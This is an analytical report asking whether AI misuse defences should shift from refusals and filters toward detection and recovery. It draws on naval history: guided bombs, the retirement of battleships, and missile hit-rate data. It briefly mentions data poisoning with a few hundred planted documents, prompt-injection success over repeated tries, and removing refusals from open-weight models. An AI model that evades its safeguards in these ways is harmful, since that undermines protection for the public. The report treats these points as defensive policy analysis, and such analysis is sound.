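# Naval armour, damage control and AI misuse: should AI safety shift from blocking harmful outputs to detection and recovery?

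## The comparison and the terms it needs

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm, for instance to write malicious software, run a fraud or get help with a biological weapon. Developers put much of their effort against misuse into training the model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering what users send and what the model returns. This report calls these two measures output hardening. Determined users keep finding ways round it, which raises the question of whether more of that effort should go into detecting misuse and repairing its effects.

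Warships offer a possible precedent. Up to the Second World War, the largest carried thick steel armour against shells and bombs. Afterwards, navies largely stopped building such ships and came to rely on missile defence, decoys, hulls divided into watertight compartments, and crews trained to fight fire and flooding.

In its strongest form, the comparison starts from the point that armour is worth buying as long as it defeats most of the weapons that reach it. Once attackers can reliably hit a ship and penetrate its plating for less than the defender spends on thicker plate, a navy gains more from avoiding hits and surviving those that land than from adding armour. Output hardening may be close to the same point. Expertise that used to be scarce is becoming easy to get, and a person whom one model refuses can rephrase the request or switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download,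 run and alter out of the developer's sight. If so, additional money does more good in detection and recovery than in another filter.

O'Neil, a retired captain in the US Naval Reserve, wrote in 1991 that attackers can acquire faster and longer-ranged weapons more easily than shipbuilders can make ships faster. He added that the volume needing protection inside a warship had grown so much that even advanced armour was too heavy for all but the most selective uses. But he concluded that survival would depend increasingly on destroying enemy forces before they could attack. His conclusion favours earlier prevention, which fits poorly with reading naval history as a lesson in recovering from damage.

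The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes some evidence that bypassing safeguards is taking fewer resources relative to building and maintaining them. Its main example is data poisoning, in which an attacker makes a model misbehave on particular prompts by planting as few as 250 malicious documents in its training data. Poisoning corrupts the model during training, so the finding bears only indirectly on refusals and filters.

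The claim to test is about how to divide resources between the barrier and everything else. The comparison does not require navies to have given up armour altogether, and they have not. The Royal Australian Navy's *Warship Survivability* (2008) still lists armour as a possible protection for magazines, where a ship keeps its ammunition.

### Susceptibility, vulnerability and recoverability

Naval engineers treat armour as one contribution to survivability. *Naval Autonomous Surface Vehicle Recoverability* (Bartlett and Savage, 2023) uses NATO's definition of survivability as the capability of a weapon system to continue its missions in a combat environment. According to the trade publication Marine Link, people in the field have used the word in roughly this sense since the 1980s. Survivability has three parts.

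Susceptibility is how likely an enemy is to find, target and hit the ship. Vulnerability is how much damage a hit does. Recoverability is how well the crew can restore the ship afterwards. The same terms can describe a mobile phone. Its susceptibility is how often its owner drops it, which a wrist strap reduces. Its vulnerability is how badly a fall breaks it, which a thick case reduces. Its recoverability is whether the owner can carry on as usual the next morning, with a spare handset and a copy of all the data. The case makes the phone bulkier, and an owner with a good backup may decide not to use one.

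Layered defences lower a ship's susceptibility. Against air attack, the Royal Australian Navy describes layers that begin far from the ship with surveillance aircraft and move inward through long-range missiles and decoys to the Phalanx gun. The Phalanx is an example of point defence, a weapon that destroys incoming missiles close to the ship. Decoys and jamming are called soft kill because they defeat a missile without destroying it. Armour, watertight compartments and duplicated machinery lower vulnerability. Many warships, for example, have two complete propulsion systems in separate compartments, so the ship can still move if it loses one.

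Recoverability is the least familiar part and depends most on people. Bartlett and Savage divide it into seven activities. The crew must know what has happened to the ship and decide what to deal with first. They contain the damage, attack the fire or flood inside the damaged zone, and restore systems, with help from other vessels where they can get it. If all that fails, they evacuate. These tasks have historically determined how large a crew a warship needs, so a navy that relies on recovery must keep enough trained sailors to do them for as long as the ship is in service.

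None of the three is worth pursuing without limit. O'Neil points out that a navy could keep a ship safe by leaving it tied to the quay, and that the difficulty is deciding how much usefulness to give up for a slightly better chance of survival. AI developers face the same trade-off. A model that refused every question about chemistry would deny help to pharmacists as well as poisoners.

### The layers of defence against AI misuse

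An attempt at misuse runs into up to four layers, beginning with what the model knows.

**Capability removal** means leaving dangerous material out of training so that the model never learns it well. Bengio and colleagues judge that this works better against complex harms, such as help with developing a weapon, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. Training datasets are so large that developers cannot easily be sure they have removed all the dangerous material. Some skills that help attackers, such as writing good code, are also too valuable to other users to remove.

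In **output hardening**, the developer tries to stop a model from outputting dangerous knowledge it may well have. Bengio and colleagues group refusal training with capability removal, because both happen during training, and treat filters as a separate layer. For the comparison with ships, it makes more sense to group refusals with filters, because both act on a request that someone has already made. On a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, the provider controls both. Someone running an open-weight model can leave the filters off and train the refusals away.

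**Misuse detection** means finding harmful use through logs, account behaviour or outside reports, either while it is happening or afterwards. It can lead to a closed account or a call to the police. Bengio and colleagues also include watermarks, which are hidden marks in AI-generated material that help investigators trace it.

**Resilience** is the ability of institutions and infrastructure outside the model to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses these four verbs to sort practical measures. Resisting means making a shock less likely or less severe before it comes. One of the report's examples is multi-factor authentication, which makes accounts harder to break into by asking for a second proof of identity. Absorbing means keeping critical functions going during the shock. Recovering comes afterwards, and adapting makes society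 less vulnerable to the next shock. Resilience therefore includes a good deal of prevention, carried out by institutions such as banks and hospitals rather than by AI companies.

Defence in depth, a phrase with military origins, means using several layers so that one failure does not by itself lead to harm. Bengio and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but let little through when stacked. If three layers each stop nine attempts in ten and fail independently, one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. The weak point is the assumption of independence. If whatever gets past the refusal training also gets past the filter behind it, the filter adds nothing, and one attempt in a hundred gets through.

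Repetition matters as much. Bengio and colleagues collected developers' own figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards. Success rates fell slowly across models released between April 2024 and July 2025, which suggests that output hardening is not futile, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance of success, a defence could stop about 93 per cent of individual tries and still have this failure rate.

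An attacker at sea uses up an expensive missile with every shot, while a person typing prompts loses a few seconds per attempt, unless the provider notices the failed attempts and closes the account. Detection can therefore make a filter more effective by limiting the number of attempts, and a plan to move money from filtering to detection would have to allow for this.

### Which naval layer matches which AI layer

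The simplest version of the comparison pairs armour with output hardening and damage control with resilience. The matches are less exact when the comparison is set out in full.

| Naval measure | Part of survivability | AI layer meant to match it | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying attackers before they fire | Susceptibility | Capability removal | Doubtful. Removal denies the attacker a weapon, which is closer to an arms embargo |
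| Point defence and decoys | Susceptibility | Output hardening, especially filters | Fair. Both act on an attack under way, before it does damage |
| Thick armour | Vulnerability | Output hardening | Doubtful. Armour works at the moment of impact, a filter before it |
| Radar and other sensors; damage reports from the crew | Susceptibility and recoverability | Misuse detection | Fair. Early detection resembles radar, late detection a damage report |
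| Watertight compartments and duplicated systems | Vulnerability | Resilience: resisting and absorbing | Good |
| Damage control | Recoverability | Resilience: recovering | Good where repair is possible, doubtful where it is not |

The comparison of output hardening to armour matters most, because the whole argument started from it. But a filter that blocks a harmful answer stops the attack before anyone suffers, as point defence such as Phalanx does when it shoots down a missile a kilometre from the ship. Navies bought more point defence after the war, so if filters are a kind of point defence, naval history could just as well support better filters.

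This reflects a difference in what the defence protects. Armour protects the ship that the enemy is trying to sink. When someone uses a model to write malicious software, the damage falls on a company or a hospital rather than on the model. Society is the ship in this comparison, and the model is more like a factory whose products an attacker might turn into weapons. On that reading, the closest thing to armour is a well-patched computer network or a building with good ventilation, both of which belong under resilience. A defender of the comparison can reasonably reply that the label matters less than the economics, because any barrier, wherever it stands, stops being worthwhile once it becomes easy enough to beat. But that reply gives up most of what was specifically naval about the argument and leaves a general claim about when barriers are worthwhile, which needs evidence from AI.

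### Earlier versions of the idea

Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison between naval armour and defences against AI misuse. The closest work comes from computer security, where engineers borrowed the vocabulary of survivability long ago.

Mead, Ellison and colleagues (2000), in *Survivable Network Analysis Method*, assumed that no amount of security can guarantee that intruders will stay out. They defined survivability as a system's capability to fulfil its mission, in a timely manner, in the presence of attacks, failures or accidents, and they looked for it in resistance, recognition, recovery and adaptation. The mission has to survive, but any single component may be lost. In their example, a financial system that shuts down for twelve hours during the power cuts after a hurricane has done its job if it keeps its data intact and then resumes service. The same shutdown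 on an ordinary day would count as failure. They list recognition, the ability to detect an attack and assess the damage, separately. Recovery depends on noticing the harm, but the four verbs of the 2026 safety report leave recognition implicit.

*Cyber Survivability*, an article from about 2019 by Wilson, an engineer at a US defence contractor, is closer to the military original. Wilson applies the three standard elements of survivability, plus detectability, to computer systems on military missions. He wants designers to assume that attacks will succeed and to concentrate on denying attackers what they want. In one of his examples, an enemy steals the ground station that controls a small drone. The enemy gains little, because two layers of encryption protect the location data on the station and the data expire after a set time. The article describes designs but gives no test results, so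 it shows that the vocabulary can be applied to computer systems, but not that the approach works better than prevention.

In Wilson's work and in that of Mead and colleagues, the defender owns the system under attack and can redesign it. An AI company can redesign its model, but it cannot redesign the hospitals, water companies and banks that would have to absorb the harm.

### When an analogy supports a conclusion

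Resemblance alone proves little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so, because the shared rules have no bearing on grouping. Likewise, similarities between ships and AI systems, however many, would not support a conclusion unless they were relevant to it.

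The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The features that the two cases share must be causally connected, in the first case, to the outcome inferred for the second. The second case must also not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid. In Hesse's view, the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids. In 2010, Paul Bartha asked similar questions in a different order. He asked what exactly links the known similarities to the outcome in the first case, and whether there is reason to think the same link could hold in the second.

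The naval comparison, like any analogy, supports a conclusion about AI misuse only if the features that caused the outcome in the naval case are also present there.

According to the encyclopedia's entry, Hesse's causal condition is too strict for science in general, and the entry gives a good counterexample. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to points. But Franklin was proposing an experiment, and a wrong guess would have mattered little. Moving money and staff away from one kind of protection against serious harm is harder to undo, which justifies Hesse's stricter condition here.

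For ships, the test has four conditions, and all of them must hold. It must have become cheaper to beat armour with weapons than to thicken the armour. Armour must have taken up weight and money that could have been better used on other defences. A damaged ship must usually have been worth saving, and there must have been time to save it. The same navy must have paid for both armour and damage control, so that money saved on one could be spent on the other.

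The last condition looks doubtful for AI. A developer pays for its own filters, while governments, hospitals and private firms pay for most of the resilience, so money the developer saves on filtering does not go to a hospital. Repair also depends on the kind of harm, since an engineer can patch a software flaw but no one can reverse the deaths from an epidemic. The comparison may therefore hold for only some kinds of misuse.

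An analogy that falls short of the test can still make an idea worth investigating, which the encyclopedia's entry distinguishes from making it probable. The entry also warns that a misleading analogy can become entrenched as researchers begin to collect the data that fit it. "Armour is obsolete" is a memorable slogan, and people who repeat it may never check the naval history. If navies gave up thick armour for reasons that had little to do with precise and penetrating weapons, the argument fails before anyone applies it to AI.

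## Why navies stopped building thick armour

On 9 September 1943, six German bombers attacked the Italian fleet as it sailed to join the Allies and sank its flagship, Roma, with two bombs. Roma was a modern battleship of 45,000 tons and the largest ship in the Italian navy. The bombers flew too high for its guns to reach and dropped the Fritz X, a bomb that a crewman steered by radio as it fell. The sinking is one of the events that best fit the claim that precise weapons made armour obsolete, so it is a good place to start checking that claim.

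### The Fritz X attacks

The Fritz X was an armour-piercing bomb with four small wings and a tail. *The Luftwaffe Anti-Shipping Missile Threat During WW II* (Bogart, 1980) gives its total weight as 3,460 pounds (about 1.6 tonnes). *Fritz X* (Cox, 2018), a history written for the US Navy, gives the weight of its warhead as 710 pounds. The bomber released it from just above 18,000 feet, up to three miles from the target. The bomb could reach 767 miles per hour and go through more than five inches (127 mm) of armour.

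According to Naval Gazing's *The German Guided Bombs Part 2* (2019), the first bomb to hit Roma passed through three armoured decks, 140 mm of steel in all, and exploded underneath the hull. The blast flooded two boiler rooms and an engine room and stopped two of the four propeller shafts, but Roma stayed afloat and the crew restored power. Six or seven minutes later, a second bomb exploded in the forward engine room, next to the magazine of the second gun turret. The propellant in the magazine ignited and threw the whole turret overboard. Roma broke in two and sank half an hour after the first hit. Cox counts 1,393 dead and Naval Gazing 1,253. Cox explains that many lower figures leave out the admiral's staff.

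The battleship Italia, sailing with Roma, was damaged but escaped. Over the following week the Germans used the same weapon on Allied warships supporting the landings at Salerno in southern Italy. *Operation Husky, the Invasion of Sicily, and Operation Avalanche* (Cox, 2018) describes these attacks ship by ship.

| Ship | Type | Path of the bomb | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roma | Battleship | First bomb out through the bottom; second burst beside a magazine | Sank in half an hour |
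| Italia | Battleship | Through two decks, out through the side, burst in the water | Took on 1,066 tons of water; carried on under its own power |
| USS Savannah | Light cruiser | Through a forward gun turret, burst in the ammunition-handling room below | 197 dead; reached Malta under its own power |
| HMS Uganda | Light cruiser | Through seven decks and the bottom, burst under the keel | 16 dead; towed away, out of action for many months |
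| HMS Warspite | Battleship | Through six decks, burst in or just below a boiler room | Took on over 5,000 tons of water; towed to Malta |

Cox records only a near miss that jammed Italia's rudder, while Naval Gazing also describes a direct hit that tore a 7.5-metre-long hole in the ship's side.

The bomb got through the decks of all five ships, so armour thickness does not explain which survived. The two light cruisers had much thinner protection than Roma, and both got home. Roma was the only ship to take two direct hits, and the second set off a magazine. Savannah's bomb also burst among ammunition, but water pouring in through the broken bottom probably kept the magazine from exploding.

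Warspite was back in action within nine months, although the navy never carried out the permanent repairs it had planned. Bogart describes a 20-by-14-foot hole in the ship's bottom, where workers at Gibraltar built two cofferdams (watertight enclosures). With the cofferdams still in place, Warspite fought at Normandy in June 1944, at Brest in August and off the Dutch island of Walcheren in November.

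The Allies countered the Fritz X without thickening their ships' decks. The man steering the bomb had to see both it and the target all the way down while his aircraft flew straight and level, so ships made smoke and fighters went after the high-flying bombers they had earlier ignored. Allied scientists also built radio jammers, which at first worked on the wrong frequency, and the Germans soon began looking for ways around them. By Bogart's account, the defenders were learning to master the weapon that autumn but had not nullified it.

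Allied commanders continued to rely on armoured ships after the loss of Roma. Three months later, in December 1943, the British battleship Duke of York led the sinking of the German battleship Scharnhorst at night in an Arctic gale, when aircraft could not have taken part. The invasion of Japan would have been the largest naval operation of the war, and the plans for it called for twenty-four battleships, according to an extract from a book by Chris Baker, a former British defence official, in WW2 Today's *What happened to the Battleship*. This suggests that the planners did not think guided bombs had made armour pointless.

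### What armour weighed and what it left exposed

Every ton of armour is a ton a ship cannot use for something else. *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992), a study for the US Navy, quotes the American naval theorist Alfred Mahan's 1911 warning that a ship of a given tonnage cannot have the highest speed, the heaviest guns, the thickest armour and the longest range all at once. Armour commonly took up about a third of a battleship's weight.

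Steel weighs about 7.85 tonnes per cubic metre, so a deck 140 mm thick weighs about 1.1 tonnes per square metre. Covering the vital middle part of a large ship, say 100 metres by 30, takes about 3,300 tonnes. Doubling the thickness adds another 3,300 tonnes, much of it high in the ship, where it reduces stability. An attacker can respond to the thicker deck by building a heavier bomb or dropping it from higher up. The attacker also has to pay for aircraft and crews, but can send them against any ship in the fleet, whereas the defender has to thicken the deck of every ship that might be a target. Defeating deck armour with bombs had therefore probably become cheaper than thickening it.

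Even on a battleship, thick plate covered only part of the hull. From the Nevada class of 1911 onwards, American designers used a scheme called all-or-nothing. As Naval Gazing's *Armor Part 3* explains, they expected armour-piercing shells to dominate fights between battleships. Thin plate was no use against those shells, so the designers gave each part of the ship either armour that could resist heavy gunfire or none. Better aiming also meant ships would fight at longer range, where shells come down steeply, so the designers moved armour weight from the sides to the decks.

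This kind of armour was designed to protect ships from gunfire. An interwar article published by the U.S. Naval Institute defines a battleship by its ability to take heavy hits as well as deliver them, with armour thick enough to keep out an enemy's shells. The article's argument excludes torpedoes, mines and aircraft bombs, which did much of the damage to battleships in the Second World War.

The worst gap in a ship's protection was at the bottom. According to NavWeaps, a reference website on naval weapons, designers never found an adequate defence against explosions under the hull. The hull traps the expanding gas, which then vents up into the ship. Double and triple bottoms help somewhat. Magnetic mines and torpedoes caused this kind of damage, as did the bombs that passed right through Roma and Uganda.

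Later, ships also came to carry radar, which armour could not protect. A radar aerial has to be mounted high to detect distant targets, and it cannot work behind steel, which blocks radio waves. An attack could therefore leave the belt, the thick plate along the waterline, undamaged and still leave the ship unable to find a target or guide a missile. As ships came to depend more on their sensors, armour protected less of the equipment they needed to fight.

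### Atomic bombs, missiles and budgets

In Hughes's account, the case for armour ended with the atomic bomb, and guided missiles had little to do with it. Planners expected to lose one ship with every hit, so they looked for other ways to survive. Precision hardly matters in this explanation, because a nuclear weapon can miss by a wide margin and still destroy a ship.

Wills (2022), in *Lessons From 40 Years of Missile Warfare*, agrees that nuclear weapons made armour seem pointless, though for a slightly different reason. Ships the US Navy used as targets in atomic tests survived severe blasts, but radiation would have killed their crews without any weapon penetrating the hull.

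Wills, an expert on US naval strategy, describes several other changes that came with missiles. Designers mounted radars on tall masts, so they had to put missiles and other heavy equipment low in the hull to keep the ship stable. Even early ship-killing missiles had 1,000-pound warheads, about 40 per cent heavier than the Fritz X's. Some later ones carried shaped charges, which drive a jet of molten metal into the armour and open a hole for the rest of the warhead.

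The masts are the weakest of these reasons against armour, because a belt would also go low in the hull, as Wills admits. He compares the force of a supersonic missile with that of a battleship's shell, but the thickest armour was built to stop such shells. NavWeaps is more careful, judging that the armour needed against large missiles, especially supersonic ones, would be too heavy for anything but a very large warship such as a battleship or an aircraft carrier.

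People often confuse two claims about armour. The first is that it could not stop the weapon, which was true of an explosion under the keel and, in September 1943, of the Fritz X. The second is that it could have stopped the weapon but was not worth its weight. The difference hardly matters for a destroyer, which cannot carry enough plate either way, but it matters a great deal to a navy deciding whether to build very large ships.

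The British decision is well documented, and it rested mostly on the second claim. According to Benbow's *The truth behind the demise of the Royal Navy battleship*, the Royal Navy ended the war with 17 capital ships, its largest warships, and had disposed of 12 by 1949. It kept the other five because the Soviet Union was building powerful cruisers and carrier aircraft still could not be relied on at night or in bad weather. Benbow's account is nearly the reverse of the popular story that sentimental admirals clung to vulnerable ships until politicians made them stop.

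When the Korean War brought extra money in 1950, the Royal Navy spent it on anti-submarine frigates and minesweepers. A few years later, ministers pressed it to return HMS Vanguard, its newest battleship, to active service, but the admirals preferred two cruisers. After Winston Churchill retired as prime minister in 1955, they proposed to use Vanguard's crew for two frigates and a ship for testing guided weapons. Vanguard went for scrap in 1960.

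Benbow's account includes missiles, but as weapons the navy wanted for itself. The admirals expected anti-ship missiles to give much smaller vessels the firepower of a battleship. Once a navy no longer needs big guns, it can give up the large armoured ships that carry them. Britain had already scrapped most of its battleships almost two decades before 1967, when missiles fired from a boat first sank a warship.

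The Royal Australian Navy's short history of the subject puts more emphasis than Benbow does on battleships' vulnerability to air power, though it too describes carriers as the better investment. Sparkes (2023), a retired rear admiral reviewing Baker's book, lists nuclear weapons, jet aircraft, guided weapons, and shortages of money and sailors together. Benbow's account has the advantage of explaining particular choices and identifying what the navy bought instead. However, his evidence covers only one navy, which was short of money. The United States could afford to give up battleships more slowly. It brought its four Iowa-class battleships back into service in the 1980s and used two of them in the Gulf War of 1991.

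Navies scrapped their battleships when the same money and sailors could do more elsewhere. Bombs and torpedoes had already got through armour or round it, but that alone had not persuaded navies to scrap the ships, so the premise that precision missiles ended armour is only partly right. Similarly, anyone arguing that AI developers should spend less on output hardening would need more than a list of successful jailbreaks. They would also have to show what the money would buy instead, and that it would prevent more harm. The British admirals also kept some battleships until they had aircraft that could take over the job. By that example, a developer would keep its filters until it had shown that detection could do their work.

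### What stayed armoured

Wills writes that only the largest warships, such as aircraft carriers, still have armour. He seems to mean heavy armour, since lighter protection is common. Magazines may still have armour, and NavWeaps recommends lightweight materials against fragments, blast and some small missiles. According to SlashGear's popular article *Why Aren't Modern Warships Armored?*, modern plate is one or two inches thick around sensitive parts of a ship, compared with 12 and 17 inches on the battleship New Jersey.

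The thin plate is meant to limit damage. It may stop splinters in one compartment from cutting cables and killing people in the next, though it will not keep out a large missile. The loss of Roma shows why magazines are a high priority. A few tons of plate around ammunition can save a ship that would otherwise be lost, while the same weight spread over the whole hull would achieve almost nothing.

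The contrast between old and new warships is also smaller than it looks. Destroyers never had much armour, even in the Second World War, beyond some extra protection around their guns. Most large surface warships today are called destroyers or frigates, so their lack of armour continues an old practice, but these types have grown. Wills notes that the British destroyer Sheffield, which an Argentine missile fatally damaged in 1982, was larger than its wartime counterparts and might have carried armour. The Russian cruiser Moskva, sunk in 2022, had none either, although earlier cruisers had moderate protection.

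### Hughes's case for staying power

Hughes thought navies had gone too far. He was concerned about staying power, the number of hits a ship can take before it can no longer fight. Anything that makes a ship less vulnerable adds to its staying power. The atomic bomb had given navies a reason to neglect staying power, but interest in it had not returned by 1992, even though the threat of nuclear war was receding. He wrote that American warships had little staying power compared with their ability to attack and to shoot down incoming missiles.

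Hughes's best argument is that a strong hull protects a ship even when its crew makes mistakes or is taken by surprise. Missile defence works only if the radar is on, the operators are watching and someone gives the order in time. If any of these fails, even a ship with excellent defences has none for those few minutes. He therefore called staying power the part of a ship's design least affected by the particulars of a battle, including poor tactics. The record of missile attacks, which the next section examines, gives this argument a good deal of support.

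He had other reasons. Close to shore, a ship has less time to react to a missile, so it depends less on its defences and more on its ability to take a hit. Staying power also helps against mines, torpedoes and gunfire, whereas missile defence mostly does not.

Hughes also worried about fleets whose ships can deal much more damage than they can withstand. He called such fleets unstable, because a weaker side that fires its missiles first may destroy a stronger one. He reached this conclusion using simple equations for missile exchanges. He acknowledged that the equations show how a ship's qualities relate to one another but cannot predict a battle, since nobody knows beforehand who will surprise whom.

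Of the qualities Hughes compared, the number of ships helped most consistently, so the study is not a case for bringing back the battleship. If one side has twice as many ships, each ship on the other side needs twice the striking power, staying power and defensive firepower to be even. When Hughes varied everything except numbers, he found no consistent preference for attack, defence or staying power. Aristomenis Lalis, a student at his school, had looked for such a pattern in 1991 and not found one either, which Hughes admitted was a disappointment. A navy could reduce the instability by building tougher ships or more of them, and Hughes thought a mixture might be best.

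The Navy centre that paid for Hughes's study had an interest in the answer. Its department for ship structure and protection oversaw the work. His argument about mistakes could still be right, and he reported the results that did not favour staying power.

The argument about mistakes carries over to AI fairly well. Refusal training and server patches work without anyone on duty, while a team that reviews suspicious accounts has to be staffed, alert and willing to act. Moving money from refusals to detection would make safety depend more on people doing their jobs well under pressure, and a fair comparison would have to count that as a disadvantage.

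### The Trump-class battleship

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the US Navy would build battleships again. *Αμερικανικό Ναυτικό* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026), a report in a Greek defence magazine, describes the plan as of late November 2026. The Navy's new 30-year shipbuilding programme proposes 15 nuclear-powered ships of at least 35,000 tons each, which would replace the planned DDG(X) destroyer.

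Commentators disagree about whether the ships would have meaningful armour. The Navy classes them as guided-missile battleships, but that name doesn't specify how thick their armour would be. By the definition in the old Naval Institute article, a battleship needs armour that can keep out the enemy's main weapon, which today is a large missile. At 35,000 tons, the ships might be big enough to carry some such armour, if NavWeaps is right about very large warships. But unless the design includes thick belts or decks, the programme is evidence that the Navy wants a large ship with many weapons, and little evidence about whether armour is worth having again.

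Much of the public debate has been about whether to spend so much money on so few ships. *China calls Trump battleship 'easier target' amid mixed US reception* (Sisk, 2026) reported in January that Chinese commentary had called the ship an "easier target". Some American analysts suspected that the real aim was to spur the country's shipbuilders into action. By June, an amendment to the defence budget in Congress had warned that the schedule might put too much strain on the shipyards, according to *Will 'Trump-class' ship be a sitting duck for Chinese carrier-killer missiles?* (Bela, 2026).

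The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses spending for Congress, estimated that 15 Trump-class battleships would cost $275 billion, or about $18 billion each, with the first costing $23.4 billion (Barrett, 2026, *Trump-class battleship program will cost $275 billion, CBO report says*). Langford (2026), in *Cost and risk questions raised over US battleship plan*, gives lower procurement figures of $17.6 billion to $18.9 billion for the first ship and $12.2 billion to $13.1 billion for each later one. Even at the top of those ranges, 15 ships would cost about $202 billion, so the two sets of figures must be based on different assumptions.

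Holmes (2026), in *The US Navy Will Never Build the $18,000,000,000 Trump-Class Battleships*, accepts the case for large, powerful warships but objects to these battleships on practical grounds. Each would cost more than a nuclear aircraft carrier, which costs roughly $13 billion. Only one American shipyard builds nuclear-powered surface warships, and it is already behind schedule. The Navy is also more than 55 ships short of the number Congress has set. Benbow's admirals faced a similar problem and gave up Vanguard for smaller ships that they needed more.

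The ships also face more political opposition. *Did The Blue Wave Just Sink Trump's Battleship?* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026), published the day after the mid-term elections of November 2026, reported that opposition from both parties was growing even before the Democrats' gains. Later that month the ships were still a proposal in a long-term plan, and Langford's estimate assumes that the Navy will not buy the first one until the 2030 budget year.

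## What missile attacks on ships since 1967 show about alertness and decoys

Hughes warned that missile defences are no use to a ship whose crew is unprepared. In *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (1994), his student Schulte, a US Navy lieutenant, collected the known anti-ship missile attacks from 1967 to 1992 and sorted the target ships by how they defended themselves. Some, mostly tankers and other merchant ships, had no defences. Others had guns, missiles or decoys but did not use them, because the crew was surprised or inattentive or the equipment had failed. The rest tried to stop the missile.

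| Target | Missiles fired | Hits | Hit rate | Hit rate in the later period, from May 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 63 | 57.5 | 91.3% | 98.1% |
| Defences not used | 38 | 26 | 68.4% | 63.0% |
| Defences used | 121 | 32 | 26.4% | 45.0% |

The half hit is a near miss that sank a wooden fishing boat.

Ships that had defences but didn't use them still did somewhat better than ships with none. Schulte attributes this to attackers keeping their distance from armed ships and so firing from worse positions. Warships were also smaller than most of the merchant ships, which made them harder for a missile to find.

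Some missiles miss even ships that do nothing to protect themselves. Schulte pooled the results for all such ships and estimated that 83 per cent of missiles would hit if there were no defences. If 83 in every 100 missiles would have hit and only 26 did, the defences stopped 57 of those 83, or about two thirds.

### How far to trust the hit rates

The Arab-Israeli war of 1973 accounts for 97 of the 121 missiles fired at ships that defended themselves. Egyptian and Syrian boats fired 47 Soviet-made Styx missiles at Israeli vessels, and all missed. The Israelis fired 50 of their own Gabriel missiles at enemy boats, and 19 hit. Outside that war, 13 of the 24 missiles fired at defended ships hit (54 per cent). The low overall figure therefore depends heavily on how well the small Israeli navy did in one month. Its boats were also small and fast, and the Styx was designed to attack much larger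 ships.

The figure for ships without defences depends just as much on one conflict. Of the 63 missiles, 53 were French-made Exocets fired at tankers and freighters during the Iran-Iraq war, and 52 of those hit. The other ten scored only five and a half hits.

Schulte read the rise from 26 to 45 per cent as a trend in favour of the missile, but the numbers are too small to establish one. The later figure comes from nine hits out of 20, and five of the nine were American missiles fired at a single Iranian patrol boat in 1988. Without those five, the rate drops to 27 per cent. If Schulte had started the later period one day sooner, it would have included four British missiles that all hit Argentine patrol boats, and the rate would have been 54 per cent.

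He also had to guess how some ships had behaved. Nobody knew whether the Libyan patrol boats the Americans sank in 1986 had tried to defend themselves, so he assumed they had, because Libya was expecting trouble. Most of the ships were small, and he warned against applying his damage estimates to ships over 7,000 tons. Wills, writing for the Center for Maritime Strategy, an American research group, points out that nearly all US Navy surface warships are now larger than that.

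### Decoys and guns

Schulte found that whenever an alert crew used soft-kill measures, every missile in the salvo missed the ship. These measures are mainly chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that looks like a ship on radar, and transmitters that jam the missile's own radar. Schulte could confirm only one case of a ship shooting a missile down.

Schulte bases the finding on six engagements and 27 missiles. Three of the six were Israeli battles in 1973. He credits chaff alone for the first, off the Syrian port of Latakia. In the later two the boats were also jamming, so it is impossible to say how much the chaff contributed. Reports disagree about whether chaff or gunfire defeated the missile in another engagement, an Argentine attack aimed at the British carrier Invincible. The clearest case is from 1988, when three American warships saw an Iranian patrol boat launch a missile and fired chaff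 at once. The missile passed down the side of the cruiser USS Wainwright. The six successes are encouraging, but a method that failed in one engagement in three would still have about a 9 per cent chance of succeeding in all six.

In the one confirmed interception, in February 1991, the British destroyer Gloucester shot down an Iraqi missile aimed at the battleship USS Missouri. Schulte cites a study that found the missile might easily have hit. There were also three reports from 1973 of gunfire bringing missiles down, but many of the officers involved thought jamming had already diverted them or soon would have. Most of the guns in Schulte's data were aimed by hand, so their poor record of shooting missiles down is weak evidence of how well automatic weapons such as Phalanx work.

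British naval staff had come to a similar view during or soon after the Falklands War of 1982. According to an archive's summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Countermeasures to Exocet* discussed chaff and jamming by helicopter, judged weapons that shoot down missiles to be ineffective, and stressed the need for early warning. The memo was about the attack on the destroyer HMS Sheffield, which had received an early warning.

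### The loss of HMS Sheffield

On 4 May 1982, Sheffield was one of three destroyers stationed west of the British carriers to protect them from air attack. Two Argentine jets approached about 30 metres above the sea, too low for the destroyers' long-range radar to detect. When the jets climbed briefly to look for targets, Sheffield's sister ship Glasgow detected them, broadcast a warning to the whole force and fired chaff. The air-defence coordinators aboard Invincible decided that the contacts were false and did not raise the alert level.

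Wills explains that a satellite telephone call was interfering with Sheffield's sensor for detecting an approaching aircraft's radar. The navy's Board of Inquiry found that the people who should have acted on Glasgow's warning were not ready either, according to Beedall's *Peace and the Royal Navy*. The officer responsible for air defence was having coffee in the wardroom, his assistant had gone to the toilet, and the officer left in charge of the operations room did not react. The captain was a submariner and his deputy came from naval helicopters, so neither had much experience of air defence, and neither was in the operations room.

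Nobody on HMS Sheffield called the captain, sent the crew to action stations, fired chaff or turned the ship towards the missile to present a smaller target. Some of the weapons were unloaded and unmanned. The officers on the bridge saw the missile coming but were so transfixed that they did not warn the crew. According to Wills, the missile hit less than three and a half minutes after Glasgow first responded to the aircraft. South African Legion's *HMS Sheffield* gives the crew's warning time as less than 20 seconds.

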